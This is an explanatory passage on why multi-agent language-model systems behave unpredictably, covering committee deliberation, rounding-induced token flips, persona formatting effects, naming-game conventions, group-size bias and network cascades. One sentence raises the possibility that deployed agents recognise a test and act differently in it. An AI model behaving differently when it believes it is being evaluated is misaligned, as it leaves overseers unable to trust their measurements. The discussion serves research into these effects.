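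Two further experiments tested which parts of the design spread differences. One removed one role's instructions at a time. For the health question, removing the chair's task of drawing the discussion together lowered the slope more than removing any other role. It also lowered the slope for all five questions tested, though the effect was clear for only two. A plausible reason is that every agent reads the chair's summary, so an odd phrase in it reaches the whole committee at once.

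The other experiment shortened the committee's memory of earlier arguments. Reducing the window from 15 arguments to 3 lowered the slope for all four questions tested, and reducing it to 1 lowered the slope for both questions the researchers tried. Shimao and colleagues conclude that agents carry small differences forward by reusing old arguments. But a committee that forgets nearly everything may be steady simply because it hardly deliberates, and they didn't measure whether the decisions became better or worse.

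### How a rounding error becomes a different word

With identical prompts and a temperature of zero, the runs on commercial servers should have been identical. Rounding is one reason they may differ. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

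To produce one token, a language model computes sums with thousands of terms, and the graphics processor divides each sum among many units that work in parallel. Providers process several customers' requests together in a *batch*. The size of the batch can change how the processor divides the sums, so the same prompt may give slightly different scores on a busy server and a quiet one. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites 2025 work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that batching and rounding together can make a model's outputs diverge. Shimao and colleagues couldn't observe the providers' servers, so they couldn't tell how much of the variation came from this effect.

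Most rounding differences have no effect on the text. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the numbers that represent a prompt inside Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, then recorded the final internal state from which each model computes its token scores. Rounding erased the smallest changes, so the final state stayed exactly the same. Somewhat larger changes set off rounding errors that grew from layer to layer, making the final state vary erratically. With still larger changes, the effect on the final state reflected the change itself, and rounding had little effect. More precise arithmetic shifted these three ranges but did not eliminate them.

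An erratic change in the internal state matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature of zero, a token that is ahead by 0.001 loses its lead if rounding moves the scores by 0.002. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie for the prompt "The capital of France is", where one token normally has a clear lead. They then tried a fine grid of nudges of at most a hundred-millionth in either direction. Neighbouring points on the grid had different top-scoring tokens about 16% of the time. The test showed how irregular the boundary between two tokens is, but did not measure how often a model comes near one in ordinary use. Islam and colleagues suspect that rounding causes many failures in multi-agent systems, but they tested only single models.

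Jaca and colleagues followed such differences through longer texts. They used a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, always took the highest-scoring token, and compared runs whose prompts differed by a tiny numerical change. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with exactly the same words while the difference remained only in the model's internal state, where it sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the model was continuing two different texts, and the runs separated quickly.

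They also limited how far back the model could read. When it could read only the current token, the runs never diverged, but with a very short window they diverged almost at once. At intermediate lengths, the nudged prompt left the window before it had changed any token, so the runs stayed identical. With long windows, the runs diverged again, but after a delay. Shortening the committees' memory may have worked in a similar way, by removing an early difference before it could have an effect. However, the results with very short windows suggest that less memory doesn't always bring more stability.

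When agents exchange only text, a small error can disappear completely, which doesn't happen in the weather. If a rounding error doesn't change any words in a message, the next agent receives the same input it would have received without the error. On a shared server, however, new rounding errors arise with every message. If five agents produced 100 messages over 20 rounds, and each message had a 1% chance of coming out differently, only about 37% of discussions would match the original word for word.

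### What one altered message does

A different word may not change the decision. To find out when it does, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, again used the deterministic committee, this time with a question about how to finance universal health care. They disturbed the model's internal state once, at a single token, and let the program continue as usual. Some of the disturbed tokens were nearly tied with another candidate, and others were well ahead.

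At near-ties, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials, or about 12%. Where the leading token was well ahead, it changed in none of 2,560. The largest disturbances were as big as the internal state itself, but even without the two largest sizes, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials at near-ties and in none of 1,920 at clear leads. The trials came from only five messages, so the percentages may not hold for others. The difference between near-ties and clear leads is more secure, because similar experiments on five other policy questions and on a smaller model gave nearly the same contrast.

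Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then selected 15 altered messages from near-ties and let the committee continue to the end. In all 15 cases, the later discussion contained lasting differences in wording, and in three of them the committee reached a different final decision. A single altered message can therefore change what a committee decides, but the researchers did not choose these cases at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. They also did not test a single agent that rereads its own earlier text, so it is unclear how much the group adds to this effect.

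### The same persona in another format

Wording can have much larger effects when it describes the agents themselves. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt described each agent as a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff.

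The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table. On average over 30 games, the agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The same change of format shifted the cooperation rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Someone who tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 might have concluded that format has little effect.

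A companion study by the same group, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), repeated the comparison and found that cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents fell from 98.2% with the paragraph to 23.0% with the list. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk changed cooperation by at most 19 percentage points, and presenting the record of earlier rounds differently changed it by at most 6.

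The companion study also tested how much of the effect depended on interaction. Against four opponents that followed fixed rules, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move, the new format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini, by 46 and 29 points, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek.

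Retaliation could produce an increase of this size. Suppose a player has a 1% chance of defecting in each round, and always defects once its opponent has defected. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it cooperates 99% of the time. If a new format raises the chance of defecting to 20%, it cooperates 80% of the time, a drop of 19 points. When two such players meet, the first defection soon ends cooperation on both sides, so the same change lowers their cooperation over ten rounds from about 91% to about 25%, a drop of about 66 points. Part of the larger drop comes from both players having the new format, which is also true in the experiment with GPT-5.2.

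Format had a less visible effect in a simulated social network, where 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds. Rewriting the GPT-5.2 agents' personas from bullets into prose barely changed whether they posted, replied or stayed silent, with the type of action matching 99.7% of the time in paired runs. But when they addressed another agent, they picked the same one in only 55% of cases, and with prose personas they more often chose agents who disagreed with them. The resulting network was less divided by opinion.

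### A changed start and a changed design

The small changes in these experiments are of two kinds. A *changed start* alters the state from which a run begins but keeps the rules the same, as when Lorenz typed in rounded numbers. A *changed design* alters the rules, for example by removing the chair or shortening the memory. Only a changed start can test for sensitive dependence, because runs with different designs belong to different systems, and nobody would expect them to follow the same path.

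Ye and colleagues make a related distinction between changing a simulation's design and changing how the prompt presents that design. Suppose a researcher claims that like-minded networks produce echo chambers. Finding that the result depends on the network helps to show where the claim holds, while finding that it depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points suggests that the result comes from how the researcher wrote the prompt.

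The persona experiments do not fit neatly on either side. The persona's meaning stayed the same, as far as a human reader could tell, but its format was present in every round and could influence every move. This made it closer to a change in the rules than to a small change in the starting conditions. The effect was large but also fairly predictable once someone had measured it, since the two formats gave clearly different averages over 30 games.

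The reworded policy questions have the same problem. Each agent received the question again in every round, so a version that slightly favored one option could keep pushing the committee in that direction. Two committees might then move steadily apart even if neither amplified the initial difference. Changing a single token is a cleaner test, because the question and instructions stayed the same and the only change introduced was one altered message, which stayed in the record.

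The effect of a design change can also be hard to measure reliably. For the GPT-5.2 social network, Ye and colleagues' first paper found that showing agents more posts strengthened the echo chambers and that making agents active more often had no significant effect. The companion study found the reverse. Both used 30 runs per setting, but the companion study compared runs with matching random seeds and, unlike the first paper, corrected for testing many differences at once. Effects this modest probably need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

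### Whether the committees are chaotic

Shimao and colleagues call their slopes practical measures of instability and, with good reason, do not claim to have proved chaos. At the steepest slope on the commercial servers, the distance between runs would double only about 2.3 times in the 17 fitted rounds, and at the shallowest it would go through barely half a doubling. D(t) also has a ceiling, so any growth must eventually stop, leaving only a short period in which to recognise an exponential curve.

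Other kinds of growth would give similar slopes. If the committees wandered at random from a common starting point, D(t) would grow with the square root of time, and fitting a line to its logarithm over the same rounds would give a slope of 0.051. If they moved apart at constant speed, the slope would be 0.102. The four measured slopes lie between 0.022 and 0.095, so they don't show on their own that small differences grew exponentially. Random wandering is plausible on commercial servers, where rounding can introduce new differences in every round. It can't explain the slopes of the deterministic committees, but a steady effect of the wording might.

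D(t) can also grow because a difference in one agent's opinion between runs spreads to the other agents. Suppose that two runs of a five-agent committee differ only in the chair's preferences, by 0.5. The committee's average opinions then differ by 0.1. If the other four agents adopt the chair's view, the averages differ by 0.5, a fivefold increase. Even agents that only averaged one another's opinions, with most of the weight on the chair, could produce this growth. Averaging does not explain everything real committees do, since *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some model families move outside the range of the agents' initial opinions.

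The evidence from single models is also mixed. Jaca and colleagues argue that their model shows signs of chaos, because nearby runs separate while the internal state stays within bounds. But the separation came in jumps, and exponential curves fitted it poorly, so they preferred to count the tokens before two runs first differed. The definition of the Lyapunov exponent also requires starting differences that shrink towards zero, which text does not allow because the smallest possible change to a prompt is one character. Inside the model, a small enough change disappears completely.

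The deterministic experiments also used only small models, with at most 7 billion weights in the committees and 1.5 billion in the work on reasoning. Larger models might have fewer near-ties or correct one another's mistakes more often, or their longer messages might offer more chances for a word to change. Shimao and colleagues' commercial runs can't settle this because they mix fresh noise with the growth of earlier differences.

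A better test would change the wording in the first round only and restore the original text afterwards. If the committee is sensitive to its starting state, the distance between runs should keep growing by a similar factor each round until it nears its maximum, and the individual agents' preferences should diverge between runs along with the average. Running the same test on one agent that rereads its own arguments would show how much of the growth comes from the group.

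## When chance decides the outcome and when group size removes it

Repeated runs of a system can end differently even if they start in exactly the same state. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, demonstrated this with 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started at zero.

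The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues averaged the difference in each song's share of a world's downloads over all 28 pairs of worlds. For comparison, they repeatedly split the people who had chosen independently into two random halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and the gap was wider in the second experiment. The second experiment also recruited differently (74% of participants were female, against 36% in the first), so comparisons between the experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each.

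Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share among the independent listeners, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, so a forecaster who knew more about either still could not have predicted which songs would succeed in a particular world.

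### Path dependence and chaos

In a system with *path dependence*, early and possibly accidental events determine which of several possible outcomes the system reaches. The simplest model is a bag that starts with one red ball and one blue. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The first draw moves the share of red from a half to either two thirds or one third, while the thousandth can move it by only about 0.1 percentage points. The share therefore settles, but chance alone determines where, and every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

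Drawing more balls doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the later draws repeat the proportions set by the early ones. The song market seems to have behaved similarly. Its unpredictability was fairly stable by the end, and Salganik and colleagues doubted that more participants would have changed the results much. Starting with more balls does reduce the uncertainty. If the bag begins with 100 of each colour, the final share of red is usually within seven percentage points of 50%.

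An early signal can persist even if it is false. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment in which 12,207 people saw download counts that researchers had inverted, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

In a path-dependent system, as in a chaotic one, a small disturbance can decide the outcome, but only if it happens at the right time. In a chaotic system, a small disturbance at any moment changes the later course, and a fresh measurement extends the forecast by only one more prediction horizon. A path-dependent system is more like a ball balanced on a ridge, where a random push decides which hollow it rolls into. After that, small disturbances soon stop mattering, and a forecaster who waits can become nearly certain of the result.

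An operator can use this difference to tell the two apart by making the same small change early in one run and late in another. If only the early change has a lasting effect, the system is probably path-dependent. An operator who wants a different outcome in such a system should act early, before the feedback has taken hold.

### The naming game

Groups of agents often need to agree on something arbitrary, such as a file format or the name of a category. The standard model of this process is the naming game, which *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapts for language models.

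In the classic version, the agents need a name for one object, and each starts with an empty list of words. At every step, the program picks a speaker and a hearer at random. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose agent A has invented "zib" and said it to B, and C has invented "tok" and said it to B. B now has both words, while A has only "zib" and C has only "tok". B then speaks to A and picks one of its two words at random. If B says "zib", they agree, B deletes "tok", and two of the three agents now have only "zib". If B says "tok", A adds it, and "tok" becomes the one word that all three have. No agent prefers either word, but a single random draw has put one word ahead. A word that more agents have is more likely to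 succeed at the next meeting, so the lead tends to grow.

Flint Ashery and colleagues used 24 copies of one language model in their version. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter. With three of them, this took about 15 rounds, each with as many interactions as there were agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

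The groups settled on some of the ten letters much more often than on others, although in theory each letter should have had the same chance. The favoured letters differed from model to model. The researchers ruled out letter order as the cause by shuffling it for every agent at every interaction.

To find the cause, they reduced the choice to Q and M and followed Llama-3.1-70B through its first three interactions. With no history, it picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference. In its second interaction, it almost always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that had just failed, and it picked M 48.7% of the time. In the third, it picked M 56.3% of the time because it responded differently to mirror-image histories. After failing with M and then Q, it went back to M in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q in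 only 45%.

The group's bias therefore came at least partly from how agents reacted to their experience, which a test of their first choice could not reveal. Later agents then met partners who already leaned towards M, which strengthened the lean.

### From 3 agents to 10,000

A group that leans towards M may still settle on Q in some runs. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report that how often this happens depends on the group's size. They studied choices within eleven word pairs, using four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B.

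Calling a language model for every move would have made large groups too expensive to simulate. But an agent remembers at most five interactions, and in each one it and its partner both choose one of two words, so it can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then ran the simulations from these probabilities. The results closely matched those from live models.

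In experiments with 24 agents and 1,000 runs for each combination of model and word pair, interaction changed bias in three ways. It could amplify a preference that single agents already had. It could also create a preference where single agents had none. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups came to favour "African". Finally, interaction could reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, yet groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

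Larger groups were more predictable. In GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", "African" won in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100.0% with 1,000. For almost every combination of model and word pair, there was a group size above which all runs that reached agreement ended with the same word. This threshold was as low as 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

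Flint and colleagues explain this with a mean-field equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts the agents that leave state k when they interact and gain a new memory, and the double sum counts those that enter it. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that this meeting leaves the first agent in state k.

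The equation describes an infinitely large group, so it contains no chance. All agents start with empty memories, so the equation has one starting point and therefore one result. Agreement on either word is an equilibrium. For most combinations, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or both kinds of agreement are stable and the empty-memory start leads to the favoured one.

A finite group deviates from this trajectory by chance. If each agent first picks one of two words by tossing a fair coin, the share that picks a given word typically differs from one half by 29 percentage points in a group of 3, by 10 in a group of 24 and by 0.5 in a group of 10,000. Chance can easily outweigh a steady bias of a few points towards one word in a group of 24, but hardly ever in a group of 10,000.

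A predictable outcome is not always agreement on one word. For the pair "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable in Llama groups, so large groups keep using both. "Old" and "young" gave a similar result. The simulations covered only groups of a single model in which any agent could meet any other. When agents added short reasons for their choices, larger groups again became more biased and more predictable, though the researchers have not yet fully tested reversals in that setting. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would need their own measurements because the preferred word varies so much between models.

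### When agreement is a lottery

The question remains why agents that have no preference agree at all. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, answers it with a model in which each agent holds a set of probabilities x for the possible words. A speaker sends a message y, and the listener moves part of the way towards it:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

The adaptation rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the listener moves. Nobody earns points, and only the listener changes.

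Suppose there are two words, every agent starts at 50/50, and α = 0.2. If speakers could send their full probabilities, listeners would stay at 50/50 and the group would never decide. But a speaker has to say one word, so it picks at random. If it says "cat", the listener moves to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60% for "cat". The listener is then more likely to say "cat" itself. If it does, its own listener will treat the word as further evidence, although the first speaker chose it at random.

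Over many runs, this sampling favours neither word on average, because the first speaker was just as likely to say "dog". But in any single run, the random steps add up until one word takes over. Tanaka calls this *memetic drift*, after genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage can spread through a population by chance. As long as the agents are perfectly neutral, every word has an equal chance of winning whatever the size of the group, although a larger group takes longer to settle on one.

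In the model, the number of interactions N agents need to reach agreement is proportional to N²/α². In experiments with made-up words and 2 to 32 copies of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5, this number grew roughly as N². Each data point combined only five trials, so the experiments support the general trend better than the exact values.

*Selection* begins when the agents slightly favour one word. Tanaka represents this with a bias h that multiplies the odds of saying the favoured word by eʰ every time an agent speaks. The chance that the group ends up with that word is then approximately

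1/(1 + exp(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α

Here m is the number of independently drawn words in each message. The formula applies to two words and an even start, and works best when h and α are small. The crossover from lottery to selection occurs around Γ = 1, when the group has about α/(mh) agents.

For example, if α = 0.1, h = 0.002 and each message is one word long, an undecided agent says the favoured word 50.05% of the time, and the crossover comes at 0.1/0.002 = 50 agents.

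| Agents | Γ | Chance that the favoured word wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 50 | 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |
| 800 | 16 | all but about 1 in 9 million |

Sending four words per message would lower the crossover to about 12 agents, because the listener could estimate the speaker's probabilities more accurately, so chance would matter less. Doubling α would raise it to 100, because each random word would affect its listener more.

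Tanaka saw the same change in GPT-4o agents that chose between "dog" and "cat". The winner varied from run to run in groups of 8, but "cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

The example also shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a group's bias by testing one agent. Distinguishing 50.05% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about four million answers. With 10,000 answers, Flint Ashery and colleagues could estimate how first choices split between Q and M only to within about a percentage point. If the measured 50.8% for M was real and biased every later choice toward M too, Tanaka's formula with α = 0.1 would give M more than a 99% chance in a group of 24. Some collective biases that seem to arise without any individual bias may therefore be individual biases that the group has amplified. But amplification cannot explain reversals, and the unequal treatment of mirror-image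 histories was far too large to be a sampling error.

The formula doesn't fit Flint and colleagues' results closely either. It implies that the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), grows in proportion to the number of agents. For "White" and "African", the log odds were 0.40 with 3 agents and 3.9 with 100, so they grew only about tenfold while the group grew 33-fold. One possible reason is that Tanaka's agents have a fixed bias, while the bias of real language models changes with the contents of their memory. The formula helps explain why group size matters, but testing a few group sizes directly is a safer way to find the threshold for a particular model.

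Drift also limits what an observer can infer from agreement. If twenty agents all recommend the same supplier, they may have combined what they knew or copied an early random choice. If the recommendation changes when the group is run several more times, chance probably decided it. If it stays the same, the cause could be good reasoning or a shared bias, and more runs alone won't distinguish the two.

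### The objection about training data

In 2025, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that the agents in the naming-game experiment may have been reproducing a known result, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about coordination games. They gave a model the study's prompt and asked whether it recognised the set-up. It identified a coordination game, answered that the best move after a success was to repeat it, and predicted rapid agreement. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that agreement is trivial if agents keep the last word that worked.

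The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They accept that contamination from training data is a problem for such experiments, but argue for several reasons that it doesn't explain their results. When they asked the models whether they faced one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. An agent that followed the advice for two players and stuck to the first word that succeeded would make it harder for a large group to agree, because different pairs succeed with different words at first.

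They also point to results that no textbook account of the game would predict. The favoured word depended on the model. Groups could abandon an established word if a few agents persistently used another, although the standard advice is to keep the word that everyone uses. Some Llama-3.1 groups switched from one established word to another without this pressure.

The reply argues convincingly that the models were not just reproducing a known outcome. In the original study, biased agreement also appeared with random six-character strings, which the models are unlikely to have seen as names in a game. The reply does not show that training data had no influence, and it could hardly do so, because training shaped all the models' reactions. A model's answer about what it recognises is also weak evidence for either side, since it may have little to do with how the model picks a letter.

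Where the agents' reactions come from matters less for prediction than whether someone can measure them. Flint and colleagues' 1,365 stored probabilities were enough to forecast how often a group would settle on each word, whatever their source. But if deployed agents recognise a test and act differently in it, the measurements could be misleading.

### Larger groups in social dilemmas

In the naming game, everyone gains from agreement. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each agent gains by taking more for itself, but all lose if too many do so. In the public goods game, contributions double and the whole group shares the proceeds equally. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource that regrows unless they take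 too much.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words and then turned them into programs. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The models produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 programs in total. These programs could play in large groups without further calls to a language model.

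The researchers then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an attitude. After each set of games, users compared results with another user chosen at random and tended to copy that user if they had earned more. A few switched at random. The table shows average welfare near the end of 2,000 cycles, on a scale where 0% is the worst total the group could have earned and 100% is the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
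|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

These averages come from 100 runs for each game and group size, and their standard errors are about one point or less. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups for two reasons. First, players have more to gain by not contributing. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 2/n of it in a group of n, so contributing leaves the player 0.50 worse off in a group of 4 and 0.97 worse off in a group of 64. Second, chance produces fewer groups made up entirely of cooperators. If half the users choose cooperative strategies, about one in 16 groups of 4 consists only of cooperators. These groups do very well, and other users copy them. This practically never happens with groups of 64, because nearly all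 of them have close to the average mixture. Larger groups therefore reduce the effect of chance here too, which makes cooperation less likely to survive.

A test with a few agents could mislead about a large deployment. Gemini's strategies did well in the common pool game in groups of 4 whatever the mixture of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even an all-cooperative group reached only half of the possible welfare. Willis and colleagues present their results as indications of risk, not forecasts of real deployments. The agents had two moves and could not communicate, and users cared only about earnings. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured the more successful strategies, although larger groups carried more risk at every strength tested.

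### Why more players can also bring more chaos

Larger groups were easier to predict in the naming game, but in the random games that Sanders and colleagues studied, adding players made learning less likely to settle.

Every agent in the naming game follows the same probabilities and meets one partner at a time, so the rate equation has 1,365 variables whether the group has 24 agents or 24 million. Group size changes only how far the group deviates by chance from the equation's solution. In a random game, each new player has its own payoffs, and every player's payoff depends on the moves of all the others at once. Each new player therefore adds variables and reactions to them, and an average over such different players would leave out most of what drives their behavior.

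The games also differ in how far the players' interests align. Two agents in the naming game always receive the same payoff, whereas chaos in the random games occurs mostly when the players' payoffs conflict or are unrelated.

A larger group also could not average out any chance effects in the random games, because their learning rule is deterministic. Averaging over many similar agents makes a group follow its mean-field equation more closely, but that equation may describe cycles or chaos. For example, a larger population would not have steadied the programs that overshot when choosing between two servers. A forecaster therefore has to find out how the averaged system behaves before relying on group size.

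A thousand copies of one model doing interchangeable work are closer to the naming game, while ten specialists with different tools and goals are closer to the random games. Many deployments will probably fall in between, such as workplaces shared by agents built on several models. Flint and colleagues expect such mixed groups to have especially rich dynamics but have not yet simulated them.

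## Cascades, thresholds and tipping points

Any agent in the naming game could meet any other. In many systems, though, each agent observes only a few others, and the pattern of links helps determine how far a change spreads. A *cascade* is a chain in which one agent's change triggers changes in others. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, set out to explain why a long series of small shocks to a network can die out before another, no larger than the others, spreads almost everywhere.

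### Agents that one neighbour can tip

In this model, every agent is either off or on. Each agent is linked to k others, its neighbours, and switches on once at least a fraction φ of them are on. It then stays on. Being on could mean that a person has bought a new gadget or that a power station has failed. At the start, one agent in a large network is on and the rest are off.

Suppose φ = 0.18 for every agent. If an agent has five neighbours, one active neighbour is 20% of them, which is enough to activate it. If it has six, one is only 16.7%, so it needs two. An agent with 20 neighbours needs four. Watts calls an agent *vulnerable* if a single active neighbour can activate it, which requires a threshold of at most 1/k for an agent with k neighbours. Here the vulnerable agents are those with five neighbours or fewer.

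In a large network with few links per agent, hardly anyone has two active neighbours at first, so a cascade from one agent has to begin among vulnerable agents. Whether it keeps going depends on how many onward links it finds. Let pₖ be the share of agents with k neighbours and z the average number of neighbours. A random link leads to an agent with k neighbours with probability kpₖ/z, because an agent with ten neighbours is at the end of ten times as many links as an agent with one. If that agent is vulnerable, the cascade can continue along its other k − 1 links. The average number of onward links is therefore

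R = Σₖ (kpₖ/z) ρₖ (k − 1)

where ρₖ is the probability that an agent with k neighbours is vulnerable. The *cascade condition* is that R is greater than 1. The purchasing agents had a similar threshold, since their rushes grew once every early dollar brought forward more than one other.

If φ = 0.18 and the links are random, the sum becomes R = z e^(−z) (1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6), which gives these values:

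| Average number of neighbours z | R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |

Global cascades, which reach a sizeable fraction of even a very large network, are possible when z, the average number of neighbours per agent, is between just over 1 and about 5.8. Below this range, the network consists of small fragments, so a cascade can't spread far. Above it, most links lead to agents with six or more neighbours, which one active neighbour can't tip. Adding links can therefore make a network less stable at first and more stable later.

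### Why most shocks die out

Just inside the upper edge of the window, most shocks hit agents whose neighbours are all stable, and don't spread. But some vulnerable agents still form one large connected cluster, and a shock that hits the cluster or an agent next to it can switch on the whole cluster. Many stable agents then have several active neighbours at once and switch on too. In the simulations, almost the entire connected network switched on this way. Watts offers this explanation as plausible but unproven.

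Cascades are therefore either very small or very large. Near the upper edge, with an average of 6.14 neighbours, Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 agents. One cascade spread through the whole network and all the others stayed small. (The formula puts the edge at 5.8, but it is exact only for infinitely large networks.) Every trial, including that one, began with the same kind of shock, a single agent switching on.

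Testing is an unreliable way to find rare cascades. If one shock in 1,000 spreads everywhere, someone who tries 500 shocks has a 61% chance of seeing no large cascade. A map of the network would be more useful. The links, the thresholds and the starting agent determine the model's final state, so a forecaster who knew all three could calculate it. Missing information about the network is enough to make cascades hard to predict, even without chance or chaos.

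When thresholds vary more between agents, global cascades occur in a wider range of networks, because more agents have very low thresholds. When the number of neighbours varies more, the network becomes more resistant to random shocks, because the agents that are easiest to tip have few neighbours to influence. It also becomes more vulnerable to shocks that start at a *hub*, an agent with unusually many neighbours. If the large vulnerable cluster contains 2% of all agents, an agent with five neighbours has a 10% chance of being linked to it, and an agent with 50 has a 64% chance.

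### The sandpile

At the lower edge of the window, cascades came in all sizes, and their sizes followed a *power law*, with cascades of exactly 10 agents about eight times as common as cascades of exactly 40. But the modeller had to set the average number of neighbours per agent to about one to produce this pattern. In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) claimed that many systems reach such a critical point without anyone adjusting them.

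Their best-known model is a grid of squares that hold grains of sand. In the usual version, a square with four grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours, and grains that cross the edge disappear. The program drops a grain on a random square, waits until all toppling has stopped, and then drops the next. Suppose a grain lands on a square that already holds three. The square topples, and if its neighbours hold one grain each, the avalanche ends. If the neighbour on the right holds three, it topples as well and may set off others.

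Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988), in *Self-organized criticality*, illustrate the idea with a pile of sand. A flat pile grows steeper as sand lands on it, and a pile that is too steep collapses. Both end at a slope that is barely stable, so this critical state is an attractor. At that slope, another grain may move nothing or may start an avalanche across the whole pile. On a simulated grid of 50 by 50 squares, small disturbances caused avalanches of all sizes up to the limit set by the grid. A forecaster could state how often avalanches of each size occur, but would need the number of grains on every square to predict what the next grain will do.

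Researchers still dispute whether the pile drives itself to a critical point. Dickman, Muñoz, Vespignani and Zapperi proposed a widely accepted mechanism in which the pile's behavior depends on its density, the average number of grains per square. New grains raise the density while the pile is quiet, and avalanches lower it by carrying grains over the edge. If this is right, the pile should settle at the density above which a closed grid, which loses no grains, topples forever instead of coming to rest.

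In *Driving Sandpiles to Criticality and Beyond*, Fey, Levine and Wilson (2009) found that the open pile settles at 2.125 grains per square, slightly below the closed grid's threshold, which large simulations put at 2.125288. The gap is only about one part in 7,400, but it is far larger than the uncertainty in either number. In a network where every site is linked to every other, the open pile settles at only about half the threshold density. Fey and colleagues still think the open pile's behaviour should reflect the closed pile's in some way, since the open pile starts to lose a substantial share of its grains at the closed pile's threshold.

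The mechanism may work better when the grains move at random. Hoffman, Johnson and Junge (2024), in *The Density Conjecture for Activated Random Walk*, study particles that wander, fall asleep when alone and wake when another particle arrives. They prove that, on a line, the open system settles at exactly the critical density of the closed one. They describe this as the first such proof in any setting. The proof does not cover grids.

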